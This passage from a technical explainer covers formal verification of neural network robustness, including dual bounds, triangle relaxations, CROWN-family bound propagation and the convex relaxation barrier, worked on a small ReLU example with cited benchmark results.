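Some increasing activation functions have no such formula. For these, the verifier can bound μz and −λh(z) separately and add the results. This bound is valid but loose, because the two terms may reach their maxima at different values of z. Splitting the interval into pieces, bounding each piece this way and taking the largest result gives a tighter bound. For −½z + ReLU(z) on [−2, 2], the exact maximum is 1. The bound is 3 with one piece, 2 with two equal pieces, 1.5 with four and 1.25 with eight. Liu and colleagues' published teaching code uses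 a single piece for sigmoids, so its bounds on such networks are looser than the method allows.

### The bound on the small network

In the small network, c is (1, 1) and the activations play the part of the output, so λ is −1 for both neurons. Each pre-activation contributes max(−2μ_i, 0, 2 + 2μ_i). The inputs contribute the maximum of −(μ1 + μ2)x1 − (μ1 − μ2)x2, which is |μ1 + μ2| + |μ1 − μ2|. The bound on y is therefore

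max(−2μ1, 0, 2 + 2μ1) + max(−2μ2, 0, 2 + 2μ2) + |μ1 + μ2| + |μ1 − μ2|.

With equal multipliers, μ1 = μ2 = μ, it becomes

- 4 + 6μ when μ is above 0,
- 4 + 2μ when μ is between −½ and 0,
- −6μ when μ is below −½.

| μ | Bound on y | Where the penalised expression is largest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | z1 = z2 = 2, any inputs |
| −¼ | 3.5 | z1 = z2 = 2, x1 = 1 |
| −½ | 3 | z1 and z2 each 2 or −2, x1 = 1 |
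| −¾ | 4.5 | z1 = z2 = −2, x1 = 1 |

Setting μ = 0 removes the penalties and gives the interval bound. More generally, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that setting all the free multipliers to zero gives the bound from IBP. A search that starts with all of them at zero and keeps the lowest bound it finds can never do worse than intervals.

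At μ = −¾ the bound is worse than the interval bound. With a negative multiplier, the penalty term is negative when z1 + z2 is above 2·x1, but positive when it is below. At z1 = z2 = −2 and x1 = 1, both ReLUs output zero, but z1 + z2 − 2·x1 is −6, so the penalty term adds −¾ × −6 = 4.5. The bound is still valid, since y never exceeds 4.5.

With the best choice, μ = −½, the upper bound on the violation of y ≤ 2.5 is 0.5, so the verifier must return "unknown". Liu and colleagues' teaching code reports "violated" whenever the best bound is above zero, which would be wrong for this property. The weaker specification y ≤ 3.5 needs only a rough value of μ, since any μ from −7/12 to −¼ proves it.

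An optimal multiplier also measures how fast the optimum changes as its constraint shifts, as Boyd and Vandenberghe explain. If the first equation were z1 = x1 + x2 + 0.1 and the boxes stayed the same, the best bound would rise by half of 0.1, to 3.05.

Strong duality holds when the best dual bound equals the true maximum. Boyd and Vandenberghe say it usually holds for convex problems but not in general. The network's problem is nonconvex, and here a gap of 1 remains between the bound and the true maximum for any choice of dual variables. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the bound from Ehlers's linear relaxation.

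### Improving the prices

Finding the best multipliers is a convex problem, even though finding the worst input is not. For fixed values of x and z, the Lagrangian is a linear function of the multipliers. The dual function is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. On the small network with equal multipliers, it is the maximum of 4 + 6μ, 4 + 2μ and −6μ, and its lowest point is where the last two lines cross. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search for multipliers can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, whereas an attack searching for a bad input can get stuck in a poor local optimum.

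Convexity also explains why equal multipliers are enough to find the lowest bound in this example. Changing the sign of x2 swaps the two neurons, so swapping μ1 and μ2 leaves the bound unchanged. Averaging the original and swapped pairs makes the multipliers equal and gives a bound no higher than theirs.

The dual function has corners where it has no single slope, so Dvijotham and colleagues use a subgradient method. A subgradient at a point is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function there and never rises above it. It needs almost no extra calculation, because its component for each multiplier is the error in the corresponding equation at the point where the Lagrangian is largest. The method subtracts this error, times a step size, from the multiplier.

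The verifier starts at μ1 = μ2 = 0, where the Lagrangian is largest at z1 = z2 = 2 for any inputs. If it picks x1 = x2 = 0, both errors are 2. A step size of ⅛ then moves both multipliers to −¼, where the bound is 3.5. The maximum now requires x1 = 1, and if the verifier picks x2 = 0, both errors are 1. A step size of ¼ then moves both multipliers to −½, where the bound is 3.

A step size of ½ would have moved the multipliers to −¾ and raised the bound to 4.5. The errors there are −3, so the next step would raise the multipliers again. Because a subgradient step can make the bound worse, the verifier keeps the lowest bound found so far and usually shrinks the steps over time. Smaller steps matter even at the optimum, μ = −½, because several choices of z1 and z2 tie there and each gives its own non-zero errors, so the next step may move the multipliers away.

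The number of multipliers grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Each step mostly multiplies by the weight matrices and their transposes, the same operations used to run and train a network, so graphics processors handle it well. For ReLU networks, De Palma and colleagues show that searching over μ alone is enough. Setting λ_{ℓ−1} = W_ℓᵀμ_ℓ removes the hidden activations from the problem, and no other choice of λ gives a tighter bound for the same μ. They used this smaller search to build faster solvers.

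The same procedure can tighten the boxes. Dvijotham and colleagues replace the specification with a single hidden neuron, bound its largest and smallest values, and use the new limits in the main problem. Any multipliers also give valid limits here, so the verifier can stop each of these smaller searches early. This doesn't help in the small network, because its hidden limits are already exact. In a large network, the verifier has to solve two extra problems for every neuron.

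### Stopping early, and guessing the prices

Every evaluation of the dual function gives a valid bound, so the user can stop the search at any time and keep the best bound so far. Dvijotham and colleagues call the method "anytime" for this reason. The search can also end as soon as a bound falls to zero or below, because that proves the property.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had derived a different dual for ReLU networks, in which the multipliers must satisfy constraints. They rewrote it so that a backward pass through the network satisfies the constraints automatically. This made the bound convenient for training, but Dvijotham and colleagues point out that it also made the search for the best multipliers non-convex.

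De Palma and colleagues tested early stopping on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs. They compared iterative dual methods, including the 2018 one, with Gurobi, which solved the corresponding linear program exactly. Gurobi gave the tightest bounds but was extremely slow. Stopping it early made its bounds much worse and saved little time, because each step takes so long. The dual methods started from the bounds given by CROWN. A few steps removed the loosest of these bounds, and more steps improved the average further. But the dual methods took about a thousand times as long as CROWN, so they only make sense when the extra tightness decides the answer.

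Multipliers that bring the bound to zero or below are also a certificate that the property holds. Anyone who has the network and valid boxes can check them by evaluating the dual function once, without repeating the search. Some true properties have no such certificate. One example is y ≤ 2.5 on the small network, because no multipliers give a bound on y below 3.

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, extended this by training a second neural network to predict the multipliers. It takes the classifier's activations and the correct label as input, and outputs one number for each equation. A bad prediction loosens the bound but leaves it valid. They trained the two networks together, so that the predictions improved while the classifier became easier to verify. This approach would not work if the multipliers had to satisfy exact constraints,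 because a neural network's output is only approximate.

This lowered the share of test images that the verifier could not prove both correct and robust, compared with training on interval bounds. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* reports that the share fell from 5% to 4.44% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, from 72.21% to 70.79% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, and from 45.92% to 41.52% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at ε = 0.01. The 2019 paper calls the gap surprisingly small.

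### Two guarantees for small networks

Weak duality doesn't determine how loose a bound will be. For a linear classifier, the bound is exact. The lead of label j over label i is a linear function of the input with weights w_j − w_i, so its maximum over all inputs within a straight-line distance ε of x_nom is the lead at x_nom plus ε times the length of w_j − w_i.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove two results for the next simplest case, a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Distances are again straight-line (ℓ2) distances, and the activation function h must be smooth. The quantity to maximise is

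f(x) = Σ_i c_i h(W_ix + b_i),

where W_i is the row of weights for hidden neuron i, and c_i combines the output weights with the specification.

If ε is small enough, a simple loop finds the exact maximum. Starting at x_nom, each round calculates the gradient of f, the direction of steepest increase, at the current point and moves to the point at distance ε from x_nom in that direction. Let ν be the length of the gradient at x_nom, and let K be an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change, which follows from the weights and the curvature of h. The loop converges to the global maximum whenever ε < ν/(2K), and each round multiplies the bound on the remaining error by εK/(ν − εK). With ν = 1 and K = 2, convergence is guaranteed for ε below 0.25, and at ε = 0.1 each round reduces the error bound to a quarter of its previous value.

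This loop is much like an ordinary attack. Attacks normally give only a lower bound on the largest violation, but f is so close to linear over such a small ball that following the gradient must lead to the worst input.

For larger ε there is an approximate result. Around x_nom, the verifier replaces f with a quadratic function that has the same value, slopes and curvatures. Maximising a quadratic over a ball is known as a trust-region problem, and efficient algorithms solve it exactly even when the quadratic is not concave. The answer differs from the true maximum by at most κε³, where

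κ = (1/6) Σ_i η_i |c_i| ‖W_i‖³.

Here η_i is the largest absolute value of the third derivative of neuron i's activation function, and ‖W_i‖ is the length of its weight vector. The solution of the trust-region problem may be below the true maximum, so a verifier must add κε³ to get a valid upper bound.

For a sigmoid, η_i is ⅛. With 100 hidden neurons and every |c_i| and ‖W_i‖ equal to 1, κ is about 2.1. The error is at most about 0.002 at ε = 0.1, but this limit grows to about 2.1 at ε = 1.

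The assumptions exclude most networks that people want to verify, including those with ReLUs, whose slope jumps at zero, and those with more hidden layers. They also fit badly with the usual specification for images, which limits each pixel separately. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 2.8, so a ball that covers every such change must have a radius of at least 2.8. Dvijotham and colleagues say that the results do not immediately apply to most practical situations, and present the work as a first step towards knowing how tight a verifier's answer will be before running it.

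### What the method could verify in 2018

The main experiments used digit classifiers with smooth activation functions because for ReLUs the best dual bound would only match Ehlers's. The 300-second limit applied separately to each of the nine wrong labels, so one image could take up to 45 minutes.

Dvijotham and colleagues compared their dual bounds with those of Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, who used semidefinite programming, a more powerful kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation. The dual bounds were much tighter. The semidefinite method gave a useful bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons, and it did not apply to networks with more than one hidden layer. But it needed only one run per pair of labels, whereas the dual method needed a new run for every image.

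The dual method compared less favourably at perturbations well above two brightness steps. Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, had obtained strong results at ε = 0.1, or about 26 brightness steps. However, their networks were trained to make their own bounds tight, while the dual method worked on networks trained by any procedure.

To test that flexibility, Dvijotham and colleagues verified networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. One was a CIFAR-10 classifier with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each. As far as they knew, their verified bounds were the first non-trivial ones for CIFAR-10, though they admitted that the "model quality is rather poor". At the time, the result mattered mainly as evidence that the method could handle harder images.

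Two other experiments used the bounds as parts of a larger calculation. In one, a network looked at the history of a software project on GitHub and predicted each day whether the project would pass 40 commits (saved changes) within 250 days. The experiment measured how often an attacker could make the prediction switch by altering the input features by up to 3% at each step. For each day, the verifier found which predictions it could not rule out. Dynamic programming, which builds the best sequence one day at a time, then chose among them to produce as many switches as possible. Since the verifier only rules out a prediction when it has a proof, the result is a valid upper limit on the number of switches. The early predictions were easy to attack because the network had little information.

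The other experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. The attacker had a limited total perturbation to divide between the two images, and the verifier had to bound the largest possible error in the sum of the digits. For example, if the true digits are 3 and 5, an attacker who makes the classifier read the 3 as an 8 changes the sum from 8 to 13. On an adversarially trained network with two hidden sigmoid layers, Dvijotham and colleagues again found that their upper bound was close to the error an attack achieved.

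## How do linear constraints cut down the boxes, and how is this done fast?

Interval bounds treat a ReLU's input and output as if they could vary independently. Three linear inequalities per unstable ReLU relate the two, and maximizing the violation under these constraints is a linear program. On the two-input network, this program gives y ≤ 3, the same bound as the best multipliers give. The two methods give equal bounds on every ReLU network. General-purpose solvers are too slow for the linear programs of large networks, so most verifiers approximate the solution by passing linear bounds backward through the layers.

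### From a rectangle to a triangle

We can plot a ReLU's pre-activation z and activation a as a point (z, a). If z can be anywhere between l and u, with l < 0 < u, interval bounds confine the point to a rectangle that runs from l to u horizontally and from 0 to u vertically. The points the ReLU can produce lie on a bent line inside this rectangle that runs along the bottom from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then diagonally up to the corner (u, u).

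Most of the rectangle is impossible. Its top left corner, for instance, stands for a large output from a negative input. Three inequalities remove as much of it as linear constraints on this one neuron can:

- a ≥ 0, which is the bottom of the rectangle;
- a ≥ z, which removes everything below the diagonal;
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which removes everything above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

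The linear constraints leave a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line, because all three corners lie on the line and any convex region that contains them also contains the triangle. For l = −2 and u = 2, the rectangle's area is 8 and the triangle's is 2.

A stable ReLU needs no triangle. If l is at least zero, then a = z, and if u is at most zero, then a = 0. Both equations are linear, so the relaxation is exact for that ReLU.

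Ehlers's 2017 linear relaxation, which many later papers call Planet after his verifier, keeps every linear layer exact and replaces each unstable ReLU with its triangle. The number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, call it the tightest relaxation of that size published by then.

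In the small network both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so the upper sides of the triangles are a1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 and a2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/2. Adding them gives

y = a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x2 cancels because the triangles keep the dependence on z1 and z2 through to the last layer. Intervals discard that dependence, so they give a looser bound of 4.

The relaxation reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 1 and the triangles allow both activations to be 1.5. The real network outputs 1 + 1 = 2 there, which happens to be its true maximum. Running the network on the input from the relaxation's best point takes little compute and can reveal a counterexample, so the verifier that De Palma and colleagues build on does this routinely.

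### Why the multipliers give the same bound

The duality method doesn't use triangles, but its best bound is also 3. For fixed multipliers, each neuron contributes the maximum of μz − λa over the pairs (z, a) on its bent line. This expression is linear in z and a, so its maximum over the whole triangle occurs at a corner, and all three corners are on the bent line. Its values at the corners are μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u, the three numbers that the verifier compares for an unstable ReLU. Replacing each bent line with its triangle therefore doesn't change the dual function for any choice of multipliers. After this replacement, the problem is a linear program, and the best dual bound for a linear program equals its optimum.

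Dvijotham and colleagues prove the same result from the opposite starting point, Ehlers's linear program. They put one non-negative multiplier on the lower sides of each triangle and another on the upper side, then show that a single multiplier λ, the difference between the two, is enough. λ penalizes violations of the lower sides when it is positive and of the upper side when it is negative.

In the small network λ is −1 for both neurons, so only the upper sides matter, as in the calculation above. Those sides have a slope of ½, and the best value of μ was −½. The search for multipliers found this value in two steps, but the triangle gives it directly. In deeper networks the best values depend on every layer at once, so the search is useful.

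*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. The smallest convex region around such a function can have curved sides. For a sigmoid with z between −2 and 2, the upper boundary is a straight line from the left end of the curve to about z = 0.92, where the line is tangent to the curve, and then follows the curve itself.

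Ehlers also gave linear inequalities for max-pooling, but Salman and colleagues point out that these are looser than the smallest convex region. The dual bound matches that region when the pooling windows do not overlap, so on such networks it can be tighter than Ehlers's program.

### Two meanings of "cutting plane"

In the 2019 article by Kohli and colleagues, cutting planes are constraints that refine the bounding boxes from interval arithmetic. The slanted sides of the triangle are cutting planes in this sense, since each cuts off part of the rectangle around one neuron. A proved bound on a sum of neurons is also a cutting plane. For example, a1 + a2 ≤ 3 removes the corner (2, 2) from the square around the small network's two activations.

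In integer programming, "cutting plane" means something stronger. The exact encoding of the network gives each ReLU a switch t that must be 0 or 1, and a solver first lets t take any value from 0 to 1. A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for every solution with whole-number switches but excludes some of the fractional solutions.

For a single ReLU, allowing fractional switches already gives the triangle. In the small network, the encoding includes a ≤ 2(1 − t) and a − z ≤ 2t. Adding these removes t and gives 2a − z ≤ 2, which is the triangle's upper side, a ≤ (z + 2)/2. This side trims the box, but it removes nothing from the relaxation that the integer solver starts with. A cut in the integer-programming sense must exclude points that the triangles allow, as a1 + a2 ≤ 2 would here, and such cuts generally need to involve several variables.

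For ReLU networks, the duality method in the 2019 article cannot be tighter than the triangle relaxation, so its "cutting planes" are not the stronger kind.

### Tightening the hidden limits

The triangle's area is −lu/2, so looser limits l and u on a neuron give a looser triangle, which loosens the limits in later layers. To tighten the limits, the verifier bounds each hidden neuron as if it were the output, as in the duality method. It works through the layers in order and redraws each layer's triangles with any tighter limits before moving on.

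If the input set is a box, the first hidden layer needs no refinement, because its pre-activations are linear functions of the inputs and interval arithmetic bounds each of them exactly.

To see what this gains, add a second-layer neuron to the small network:

z3 = a1 + a2 − 2.5,  a3 = ReLU(z3).

Intervals allow a1 and a2 to both reach 2 at once, which gives z3 a range of [−2.5, 1.5]. The triangles imply that a1 + a2 is at most 3, which lowers the upper limit on z3 from 1.5 to 0.5. The lower limit stays at −2.5, which the network reaches at the input (−1, 0).

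The new limit shrinks the third neuron's triangle to a third of its former area. With the interval limits, the triangle's upper side is a3 ≤ 0.375(z3 + 2.5). Since z3 + 2.5 equals a1 + a2, which is at most 3 in the relaxation, the linear program gives a3 ≤ 1.125. With the refined limits, the upper side is a3 ≤ (z3 + 2.5)/6, and the bound falls to 0.5. Both programs use the triangle relaxation, so the difference comes entirely from the limits.

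In the real network a3 is always zero, because a1 + a2 never exceeds 2. But the refined upper limit is still above zero, so the neuron remains unstable. Proving that it is always off means proving y ≤ 2.5, which the triangles can do only on a slightly smaller input set. If each input runs from −s to s, the triangles give z3 ≤ 3s − 2.5, which proves the neuron off for s up to about 0.83, compared with 0.625 for intervals. Once the verifier proves a neuron always off or always on, it can replace the neuron with a linear equation, which adds no error to later layers.

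Refinement takes a lot of computation because it adds two problems per hidden neuron. The problems within a layer are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel, but it has to process the layers one after another. According to De Palma and colleagues, a medium-sized convolutional network has thousands of such bounds.

Salman and colleagues solved a linear program exactly for every limit of every neuron. Their experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. For an adversarially trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, at ε = 0.1, the share of test images that they could not prove both correct and robust fell from 71.34% with a fast approximation to 61.59% with all the linear programs solved exactly. This is a modest gain for so much computation, and the triangle relaxation itself limits how much larger it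 could be.

Most verifiers therefore compute the limits for the hidden layers with a fast method and save the slower one for the output, where a single bound determines whether the proof succeeds.

### One pass backward: Wong–Kolter and CROWN

The faster methods simplify the triangle, which has one upper side and two lower sides. Bound propagation replaces the two lower sides with a single line, a ≥ αz, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. Every such line stays on or below the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative.

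With one line above each ReLU and one below it, the verifier can bound the output by substitution instead of solving a linear program. It starts by writing the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. To get an upper bound, it replaces each activation with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The sum is now a linear function of that layer's pre-activations, which are linear functions of the previous layer's activations. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left, then maximises the resulting linear function over the input set.

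In symbols, let g_i be the weight on activation i of some layer. The weight on its pre-activation becomes

v_i = g_i u_i/(u_i − l_i) if g_i ≥ 0,  v_i = α_i g_i if g_i < 0,

and the weights on the previous layer's activations are Wᵀv. The constant term grows by bᵀv, and by −g_i u_i l_i/(u_i − l_i) for each positive g_i. These formulas are for unstable ReLUs. A ReLU that is always on passes its weight through unchanged, and one that is always off passes nothing.

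In the small network, both weights start at 1. They become ½ on z1 and z2, then 1 on x1 and 0 on x2, with a constant of 2. The pass therefore gives x1 + 2, as in the earlier calculation. It reaches the optimum of the linear program immediately because both weights are positive, so the lower lines are never used.

The numbers −v_i are also a set of multipliers. De Palma and colleagues show that each of these passes computes the dual bound for one particular set of multipliers. Bound propagation can therefore be seen as a quick guess at the multipliers, which slower methods can use as a starting point.

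The methods in this family differ mainly in the slope α of the lower line. Wong and Kolter's method makes it parallel to the upper line, with α = u/(u − l). Fast-Lin and DeepZ use the same pair of lines. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 if u is smaller, which minimizes the area between the two lines. For l = −1 and u = 3, the area is 6 with α = 0, 3 with Wong and Kolter's slope and 2 with α = 1, compared with 1.5 for the triangle.

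Choosing a slope that gives a small area is a sensible rule of thumb, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. Suppose we want an upper bound on y − 3·ReLU(x1), which adds one more ReLU to the small network. The upper lines give y ≤ x1 + 2 as before, and the lower line for the new ReLU gives −3·ReLU(x1) ≤ −3αx1. The bound is the largest value of (1 − 3α)x1 + 2 for x1 between −1 and 1, which is 2 + |1 − 3α|.

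| Slope α of the lower line | Where it comes from | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CROWN, if it chooses the flat line | 3 |
| ⅓ | the best possible choice | 2 |
| ½ | Wong–Kolter | 2.5 |
| 1 | CROWN, if it chooses the steep line | 4 |

The limits −1 and 1 are equally far from zero, and published versions of CROWN break this tie differently. The best slope gives an upper bound of 2, the same as the linear program with the full triangle, while the true maximum is 1.

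A backward pass can give looser bounds than intervals. For example, the lower limit of z3 requires a lower bound on a1 + a2. Intervals give a1 + a2 ≥ 0, since ReLU outputs are never negative, but the lower lines with Wong and Kolter's slope of ½ give only a1 + a2 ≥ (z1 + z2)/2 = x1 ≥ −1.

The remedy is to compute both and keep the tighter limit for each neuron. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) generalizes this by letting the user choose how many layers back each layer's linear bounds reach. If they reach back zero layers, the scheme is plain interval propagation. If they are used only for the output, it is CROWN-IBP, and if every layer traces its bounds back to the input, it is CROWN. When De Palma and colleagues need limits on hidden neurons, they similarly keep the better of CROWN's and Wong–Kolter's results in each layer. In their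 tests, the two methods took about the same time, and CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average.

### Optimising the slopes: α-CROWN

Salman and colleagues had left the slopes free in the backward pass. α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, optimises them. It starts from CROWN's slopes, works out how changing each one would affect the bound, and adjusts them all slightly to tighten it. It then repeats the pass with the new slopes, keeping each between 0 and 1. Any slopes in that range give a valid bound, so this method too can stop at any time.

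In the example above, the bound at α = 0 is 3 and falls by 3 for each unit that α rises. A step size of 0.1 moves α to 0.3, where the bound is 2.1.

Choosing the slope α also divides a neuron's dual variable between the triangle's two lower sides, because the line a ≥ αz is a mixture of them, with weight α on a ≥ z and weight 1 − α on a ≥ 0. If the limits on the hidden neurons stay fixed, and are no tighter than the relaxation could prove by itself, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. A search is not guaranteed to find them, because slopes in different layers multiply one another and the problem is not convex. Dvijotham and colleagues had noted this drawback in Wong and Kolter's version of the dual.

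α-CROWN can also use separate slopes for the hidden limits and optimise those at the same time. It may then end up below the linear program's optimum for the original limits, just as the bound on a3 fell from 1.125 to 0.5 once z3 had a better upper limit. Its successor β-CROWN adds multipliers for case splits.

### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel and colleagues instead keep the search convex and make it smaller. They make two copies of every hidden pre-activation, one as the output of a linear layer and the other as the input of the ReLU that follows, and use multipliers to penalise any difference between the copies. The network then splits into pieces, each made of one ReLU layer and the linear layer after it, and the verifier can maximise over each piece separately. Within a piece, every unstable ReLU keeps its triangle, so the verifier only has to compare the values at its three corners.

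This is equivalent to the 2018 dual with the best λ for each μ, so the search is only over μ. The best bound from either method equals that of the linear program, but a poor choice of λ loosens the 2018 bound.

In the three-neuron network, we can bound a3 from above with z3 in its refined range of [−2.5, 0.5]. With multipliers μ of −1/12 on each of the two first-layer equations and −1/6 on the equation for z3, the decomposition gives a3 ≤ 0.5, which is the linear program's optimum. With the same μ and λ = 0, the 2018 dual gives a looser bound of 7/6, or about 1.17. It reaches 0.5 when both entries of λ are −1/6, but a search has to find those values as well.

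Bunel and colleagues offer two ways to improve the multipliers. One is the same kind of subgradient method as in 2018. The other, a proximal method, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between the copies. This makes the inner problem smooth enough that a formula gives the best step size, so users don't have to tune it, but they still have to choose the strength of the penalty. The final bound is computed from the multipliers without the penalty, so it is valid even if the inner problem was solved only roughly.

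Given the same computing time, the subgradient method consistently produced tighter bounds with the decomposition than with the 2018 dual, and the proximal method gave even tighter bounds on average. The difference was larger on a network with ordinary training, where the 2018 dual still gave rather loose bounds for some images after 1,040 steps.

### How the solvers compare

All these methods work on the same relaxation or a simplification of it:

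| Method | What stays fixed | What it optimises | Can it reach the linear program's optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong–Kolter | both lines of every ReLU | nothing | only in special cases |
| CROWN | both lines of every ReLU | nothing | only in special cases |
| α-CROWN | the upper lines, for given limits | the lower slopes, sometimes for the hidden limits too | yes, but the search may miss it |
| 2018 dual | the hidden limits | two sets of multipliers, μ and λ | yes, with enough steps |
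| Lagrangian decomposition | the hidden limits | one multiplier per hidden neuron | yes, with enough steps |
| Gurobi | the hidden limits | the linear program itself | yes |

Stopping Gurobi early saves little time, and some other standard solvers approach the maximum from below, so stopping them early gives no valid upper bound. Standard solvers also usually treat a convolution, which applies the same few weights all over an image, as one huge matrix. Methods built for neural networks can use the fast convolution routines already written for training. Bunel and colleagues could bound several hundred problems at once on one graphics processor.

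De Palma and colleagues measured how much this helps inside a complete verifier, one that splits unstable ReLUs into their on and off cases and bounds each case. They changed only how the verifier bounded the output. The table shows averages over 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs. Each property had a one-hour limit, and a timeout counts as a full hour.

| Bounding method | Time (seconds) | Cases bounded | Timed out |
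|---|---|---|---|
| Better of Wong–Kolter and CROWN | 3,043 | 736,415 | 84% |
| 2018 dual | 639 | 73,592 | 13% |
| Decomposition, subgradient | 562 | 74,274 | 12% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 499 | 80,704 | 10% |
| Gurobi | 1,237 | 2,737 | 17% |

Gurobi had the tightest bounds and needed by far the fewest cases, but it processed only about two per second. The proximal method processed about 160 per second, which more than offset its looser bounds. The single-pass methods were faster still, but their bounds were so loose that they timed out on most properties. They also had to start from scratch on every case, whereas the iterative methods could start with the multipliers from the case they had just split.

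The comparison partly reflects a difference in hardware, because Gurobi ran on six processor cores and the other methods ran on a graphics processor. In the 2020 experiments by Bunel and colleagues, Gurobi ran on a single core and averaged 2,912 seconds on a similar set of problems, while the proximal method averaged 891 seconds. Neither comparison includes α-CROWN. Each α-CROWN step needs a backward pass to compute the bound and some further work to find the direction of improvement, so its running time is roughly CROWN's multiplied by the number of steps.

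The test problems also favour methods in the middle of the range. Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar assembled them by adjusting the perturbation radius for each image until the problem was neither easy nor hopeless for an earlier verifier. A single CROWN pass settles many easier properties, which makes the extra tightness unnecessary for them.

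## Why can the bound fail to prove a property that is true?

A verifier can fail to prove a true property because it stopped searching for multipliers too early, because its limits on the hidden neurons were loose, or because the relaxation allows values that the network never produces. With more computing time, the verifier can finish the search and tighten the limits, but the relaxation stays the same. On the two-input network, the true maximum of y is 2 and the best triangle bound is 3, so the verifier can prove y ≤ 3.5 but cannot prove y ≤ 2.5, however long it runs.

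### The point that blocks the proof

The relaxation reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where both activations can be 1.5 instead of 1. When x1 is 1, the pre-activations are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2, which are never negative, so both ReLUs are on and each activation equals its pre-activation.

The triangle does not capture this fact, because it relates a1 only to z1. The point z1 = 1, a1 = 1.5 lies on the triangle's upper side, three quarters of the way from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). The network produces z1 = −2 only at the input (−1, −1) and z1 = 2 only at (1, 1), and mixing those two inputs in the same proportions gives (½, ½). The same calculation for the other neuron gives (½, −½). Neither equals (1, 0), the input that the relaxation pairs with these activations. Each triangle does not include which inputs produce its corners, so the relaxation can add two activations from different inputs.

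### Telling the causes apart

Suppose the property were y ≤ 3.2. With both multipliers at −¼, the bound is 3.5, which is too high to prove the property only because the search for multipliers is unfinished. A few more steps lower the bound to 3, which proves it.

Suppose a fast method had returned limits of ±2.5 for z1 and z2 instead of the exact ±2. The upper sides of the triangles become a ≤ (z + 2.5)/2, and the best bound on y rises to 3.5. No choice of multipliers can lower it back to 3, so the verifier has to recompute the limits.

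Even with exact limits and the best multipliers, the relaxation's own error remains, which is the gap between 3 and 2. In deeper networks, this error also loosens the limits on hidden neurons. For the neuron z3 = a1 + a2 − 2.5, the triangles can lower the upper limit only to 0.5, but the true upper limit is −0.5. Unlimited time therefore gives the tightest limits that the relaxation can prove, which may still be looser than the true ones.

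### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers shares the same limit on how tight their bounds can be. Their framework keeps the linear layers exact and replaces each activation function with a convex function below it and a concave function above it, both valid between the neuron's lower and upper bounds. CROWN, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, interval propagation, Wong and Kolter's method and the 2018 dual all fit this description or solve an equivalent problem.

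The tightest relaxation in the family uses the smallest convex region around each activation function, which for a ReLU is a triangle. For given bounds on the hidden units, no other relaxation in the family can produce a better final bound, and even the best multipliers only match it. Salman and colleagues call this limit on tightness a convex relaxation barrier.

α-CROWN appeared a year later and stays under the same ceiling as long as it does not split cases, because the hidden limits it finds are no tighter than those from a linear program for every neuron.

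Salman and colleagues computed the barrier exactly to find out whether it matters in practice. Their study required solving around 100 million linear programs and took more than 22 years of processor time. They estimated that ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would take about 11 days without parallel computing, at ten seconds per program.

One experiment tested small fully connected networks on the MNIST test set. The table shows results for the network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, after three kinds of training. The percentages are bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that the network mislabels either as they are or after some allowed perturbation. The mixed-integer (MIP) solver had a one-hour time limit.

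| Training | ε | Errors the MIP solver found | Not ruled out by the MIP solver | Not ruled out by exact linear programs | Not ruled out by Wong–Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
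| On the Wong–Kolter bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the Wong–Kolter bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the MIP solver proved 65.63% of the test images robust and the linear programs proved 38.41%. So at least 27% of the test images are robust, but no method in the framework can prove it. The barrier almost disappears for the network trained on the Wong–Kolter bound at ε = 0.3, where the linear programs miss only 0.32% of the images, but that network mislabels 39% of the unperturbed digits.

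A second experiment compared the largest radius each method could prove with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. It covered more networks, including convolutional ones and some with nine hidden layers, but only ten images from each dataset. The radii below are averages for MNIST.

| Network and training | Wong–Kolter throughout | Exact program for the output only | Exact programs everywhere | Attack succeeds |
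|---|---|---|---|---|
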